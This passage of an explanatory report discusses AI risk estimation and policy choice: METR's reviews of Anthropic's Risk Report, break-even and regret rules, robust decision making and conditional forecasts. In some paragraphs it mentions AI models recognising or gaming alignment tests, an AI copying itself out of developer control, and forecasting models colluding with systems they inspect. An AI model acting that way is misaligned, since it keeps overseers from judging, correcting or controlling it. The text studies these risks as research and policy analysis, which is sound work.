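The workshop's most practical suggestion was to keep a list of every assumption and the evidence for it, and to review the model whenever new evidence undermines an assumption. A company might review its model after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable system, instead of waiting for an annual review. The participants thought that developers should build the basic models, that outsiders should challenge them, and that an organisation should not audit a developer it also advises.

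### METR's review of Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reaches an overall judgement without adding up the probabilities of scenarios. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous report.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. The next three are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that unnoticed misalignment limited to certain situations would also do little expected harm. The fifth and sixth are that any such misalignment would probably not lead to a catastrophe. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the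 eighth is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The seventh claim is about completeness. If Anthropic has overlooked an important route to catastrophe, its other claims could all be true and the overall rating still be too low. Reactor analysts faced the same problem in the 1970s, but they at least had several hundred reactor-years of experience to check against.

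Anthropic calls unnoticed misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and gives four arguments, from each of which it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be reasonable, depending on how the arguments combine. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and each argument cuts the odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value. Four independent arguments would bring the odds down to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%. If the arguments shared a weakness and together counted as only one, the odds would be 1:3, or 25%. Anthropic warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one of the four arguments.

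In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had shown the models to be well aligned or had strong enough safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

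A catastrophe can happen only if the models have the abilities it would require, and METR used this necessary condition to put an upper bound on the risk. This bound gets weaker with each more capable model, and Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Once the models are capable enough, a low risk rating has to rest on evidence about alignment and safeguards, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

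The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during its checks. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring, which the low rating partly relied on, was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

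In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a September essay giving her own views, Cotra (2026) explains why an outside reviewer can't simply verify a company's claim that its models are safe. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that the system has learned to pass them. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

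In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR's reviewers had much more access for the August report, including a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. But if experts with that much access can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company may not get the warning in time.

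## Making decisions with a range instead of one probability

A government that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe precisely may still be able to tell whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the level at which the measure's expected benefits equal its cost.

### When the range settles the choice

Suppose a measure costs C and would completely prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. If the catastrophe has a probability of p, the measure saves p × L on average, so it pays when

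p > C / L.

C/L is the break-even probability. The table below compares it with the earlier range of 3.35% to 33.35% for three measures with made-up costs, assuming a loss of $1 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Net gain if the risk is 3.35% | Net gain if the risk is 33.35% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2% | $13.5 billion | $313.5 billion | Adopt |
| $100 billion | 10% | −$66.5 billion | $233.5 billion | Not settled |
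| $400 billion | 40% | −$366.5 billion | −$66.5 billion | Reject |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% should both adopt the $20 billion measure and reject the $400 billion one. They need to resolve their disagreement only for the $100 billion measure. Research on the risk helps them only if it could move one end of the range past 10%. For example, capping the risk in the unlisted futures at 20% lowered the top of the range to 9.35%, which would be enough to reject the measure.

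The loss can be as hard to estimate as the probability. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending reduces it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

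People's attitudes to risk also affect the break-even probability. In a later presentation, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for the rapid growth that AI might bring. The answer is 33% if each percentage increase in consumption always adds the same amount to people's welfare. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%.

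If the range of 3.35% to 33.35% were for extinction, someone who would accept a risk of at most 2% would refuse to develop the technology at any probability in the range, while someone who would accept up to 33% would agree to develop it at almost any of them. These two people could agree about the probability and still make opposite choices.

### Measures that remove only part of the risk

Few measures would prevent a catastrophe completely. If a measure removes a fraction e of the risk, it pays when

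p > C / (e × L).

If each measure in the table removes only a quarter of the risk, the break-even probability for the $20 billion measure rises from 2% to 8%. That is inside the range, so the choice is no longer clear. For the $100 billion measure, it rises from 10% to 40%, which is above the whole range, so the government can now reject it.

A measure may also work in some futures and not in others. In the earlier table, the future in which companies race without outside testing has a 15% probability and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose a law requiring outside tests would cut that risk to 5% and change nothing in the other futures. It would lower the total risk by 0.15 × 5, or 0.75 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that would reduce the expected loss by $7.5 billion. The reduction is the same whether the total risk is 3.35% or 33.35%, because the law doesn't change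 the risk in the unlisted futures.

If the law could also raise or lower the risk in the unlisted futures by up to five points, it could lower the total risk by as much as 2.25 points or raise it by as much as 0.75. The government would then need evidence about the law's side effects more than it needed a better estimate of the total.

### When the break-even probability is inside the range

The range didn't show whether the government should adopt the $100 billion measure. One option is precaution, which means comparing the worst cases. At the top of the range, doing nothing has an expected cost of $333.5 billion, so the government should spend the $100 billion. The same rule would justify spending $330 billion, even though the risk might be only 3.35%.

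This rule uses only the top of the range, and that figure is hard to believe. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models of climate and the economy, describes worst-case rules as often too conservative.

A more moderate kind of precaution does not assume the worst. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators will continue to lack information about AI systems that develop rapidly and whose failures can spread through connected systems. It recommends that governments be able to act early, expand their measures if necessary and adapt them quickly as conditions change. Starting with a small measure wastes less money if the danger turns out to be low, but the measure may be too weak if the danger arrives suddenly.

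Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice available. If the government adopts the $100 billion measure and the risk is 3.35%, it wastes $66.5 billion. If it rejects the measure and the risk is 33.35%, it loses $233.5 billion that it could have saved. The rule therefore favours adopting the measure, because that choice has the smaller maximum regret.

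For a measure that costs $250 billion, the largest regret is $216.5 billion from adopting it and $83.5 billion from rejecting it. A government that minimises its largest regret would reject the measure, but one that considers only the worst case would adopt it.

To minimise its largest regret in a yes-or-no choice, the government compares the break-even probability with the middle of the range, here 18.35%. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar midpoint rule for treatments whose effects researchers know only within bounds, and shows that mixing the two actions can reduce the largest regret further. If the government could pay 78% of the cost of the $100 billion measure and get 78% of the benefit, its largest regret would be about $52 billion. But many AI measures don't scale like this. A limit on training that covers 78% of companies might achieve very little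 if the others carry on.

The midpoint also depends on how much probability the analyst gives to the unlisted futures. Raising that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the earlier range to 2.4% to 52.4%, with a midpoint of 27.4%. A government that minimises regret would now adopt the $250 billion measure, even though it has no new evidence of danger.

Analysts can still use probabilities for the parts of a problem where they have some basis for them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each climate model, but keeps the models separate and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. It concludes that allowing for disagreement between models favours faster cuts in emissions. AI analysts could do the same with models of AI progress that have different equations.

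### Testing policies in simulated futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. They look for a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely future.

The people involved in a decision first agree on their goals, the policies to compare, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. A computer then simulates every policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes. They show the decision-makers what each policy would gain or lose under those conditions. Finally, they try to revise the policies to fix their weaknesses, and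 test the new versions in the same way.

An early study compared four climate policies: carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers chose 1,611 futures that fitted the economic and energy record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten among these futures. Combining taxes and subsidies performed best across the range.

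For AI, analysts might evaluate a law that requires outside tests before a company releases a model. Suppose the law keeps damage below an agreed limit in 820 of 1,000 simulated futures, and that in 150 of the 180 failures, companies had used dangerous models internally for months before release. Lawmakers could then require the tests before internal use too.

They could also decide in advance when to reconsider the law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends reassessing plans when specific events occur, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks by themselves, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

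The 820 successes don't mean that the law has an 82% chance of working, because the analysts chose the futures to cover many conditions, not to match how likely each one is. Philosophers have asked whether the method still relies on hidden probabilities, since success in most of the simulated futures is a good reason to choose a policy only if those futures deserve roughly equal weight. This objection matters less when analysts use the method to find a policy's weaknesses. But they can only find weaknesses that the model allows, so if every simulated company obeys the law, they won't learn what happens when one cheats.

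Nobody seems to have published a sound application of the full method to AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which proposes developing one, reports that its author knew of no existing work of this kind. It warns that companies and governments may keep the relevant warning signs secret until it is too late to prepare. Policy groups that use the same model could also all overlook the same danger.

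Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making but doesn't carry out such an analysis. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. One such emergency is an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Each organisation would state what would make it act and what it would do, and the registry's staff would look for gaps.

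Organisations could file such plans without agreeing on the probability of the emergency. Mengesha argues that organisations would also be more willing to act if they could see one another's plans. He cites experiments with climate games in which players wanted to cooperate but stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they didn't know exactly where the danger began. This suggests that publishing a wide range for the risk without an agreed plan could make cooperation harder.

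### The dispute over using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on AI risk forecasts for costly restrictions, but not to the forecasts as academic work or to companies using them privately. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A range doesn't avoid this objection if both of its ends are guesses.

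Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates up. It gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, but only a small penalty for overestimating a rare event, so someone who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to report 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that estimates could be too low for other reasons, but they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

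Another worry is that an enormous loss can justify almost any measure. As L grows, the threshold C/L approaches zero, and if L is infinite, any measure with a finite cost is justified at any risk above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Finite losses can raise the same problem. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which might seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it unwise to base such a decision on a number with no method behind it.

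They want governments to choose policies that suit many possible levels of risk and are helpful overall even if the risk is negligible. If a measure has other benefits worth B, and would prevent the catastrophe completely, it pays when

p × L + B > C.

If B is larger than C, the measure is worth taking even when p is zero. Better computer security for hospitals might be an example, if it prevents enough ordinary crime to cover its cost.

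*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader's comment objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in that claim too. The reader agrees that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high. For instance, subsidizing the open release of powerful AI models might be a good policy if the danger is negligible and a terrible one if it isn't.

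Requiring measures to be worth their cost even if there is no risk can also rule out good ones. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and has $80 billion in other benefits. It loses $20 billion if there is no risk, but if it would prevent a $1 trillion loss, it is worth its cost whenever the risk of that loss is above 2%. A government that rejects it on financial grounds is acting as though the risk is below 2%, whether or not it publishes a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody has shown the risk to be that high. Supporters of the measure would then have to argue that the risk is at least 2%, which is still much easier than defending a precise estimate.

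Defenders of forecasting add that "negligible" is also an estimate, but one nobody can check. Different people attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of the same problem with numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. But because she gave a number, listeners could at least see how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

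Explicit numbers also make people accountable for whether they change their minds. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. Readers could compare the forecasts with the outcome within weeks, which they can't do for a forecast about 2050.

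Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting can help policy when the outcome is clear and comes soon enough to check. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and its effects on jobs. The two sides disagree about whether accuracy on such questions is a reason to trust someone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and so far there is little evidence that it is.

### What conditional forecasts add

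Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't seriously considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have shown them what to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a forecast of 20% reveals little about whether a particular action would change the risk. It recommends asking how the forecast would change under different policies.

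In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
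| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

If AI reaches that level of ability, the safeguards lower the annual risk by about 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, so the safeguards would be worth about $8.5 billion a year. People can use this comparison without agreeing on the total risk from AI. It is approximate because the difference between two median forecasts may not equal the median of the differences.

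A conditional forecast can also stay useful when people are wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. But the experts had also forecast the annual risk if AI reached that level, with a median of 1.5%, so policymakers already had an estimate for the new situation.

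Experiments can test some of the links in such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes Active Site's randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, and the estimates moved much closer together. They also predicted that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. New evidence did more to bring forecasters together than four months of argument had done in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, though their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

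Other conditional forecasts, like the expert panel's 1% and 5% for 2050, depend on the pace of AI progress. Optimists and pessimists both told the Forecasting Research Institute that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel also expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. People will be able to check that forecast much sooner than the ones for 2050.

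The four-point gap between the panel's forecasts for 2050 doesn't show how much a law to slow AI would reduce the risk. Progress might be slow because a technical obstacle holds everyone back, whereas a law in one country might let less careful foreign companies take the lead. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, says that forecasts of what a particular regulation would change are more relevant to a decision, but depend heavily on the details of the regulation. Forecasts of the risk if companies carry on as planned can show that action is needed, but not which action to take.

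He proposes using forecasts of that second kind to trigger intervention by a regulator. Several AI models would inspect every leading company's code, training runs and research notes, and estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1 to 12 months. If the estimate was high, the regulator could pause development until the forecast for resuming it had fallen for a fixed period. One sample question is whether, if OpenAI released a future model without extra biological safeguards, access to it would contribute substantially to an incident that killed at least a million people by June 2029.

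Abaluck wants the models to perform well against human forecasters first. In June 2026 he judged the best ones to be about as accurate as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. He also acknowledges that they might collude with the systems they inspect. The hardest part may be choosing the probability that triggers a pause. He thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds for separate analysis. The break-even rule implies that the threshold should depend on how much would be lost by pausing and how much risk the pause would remove, so a two-month pause could have a lower threshold than an indefinite ban if it removed enough of the risk.

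Forecasters also have to decide which conditional questions to ask. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find useful ones by asking experts to build simplified Bayesian networks of questions about AI risk. Suppose a government puts the risk at 5% and would adopt a measure if its estimate rose above 10%. A planned experiment has a 20% chance of revealing a serious weakness in AI safeguards, which would raise the estimate to 17%. Otherwise the estimate would fall to 2%. The experiment is worth considering because one possible result would change the decision. If the experiment could only move the estimate to 4% or 6%, the government would reject the measure either way.
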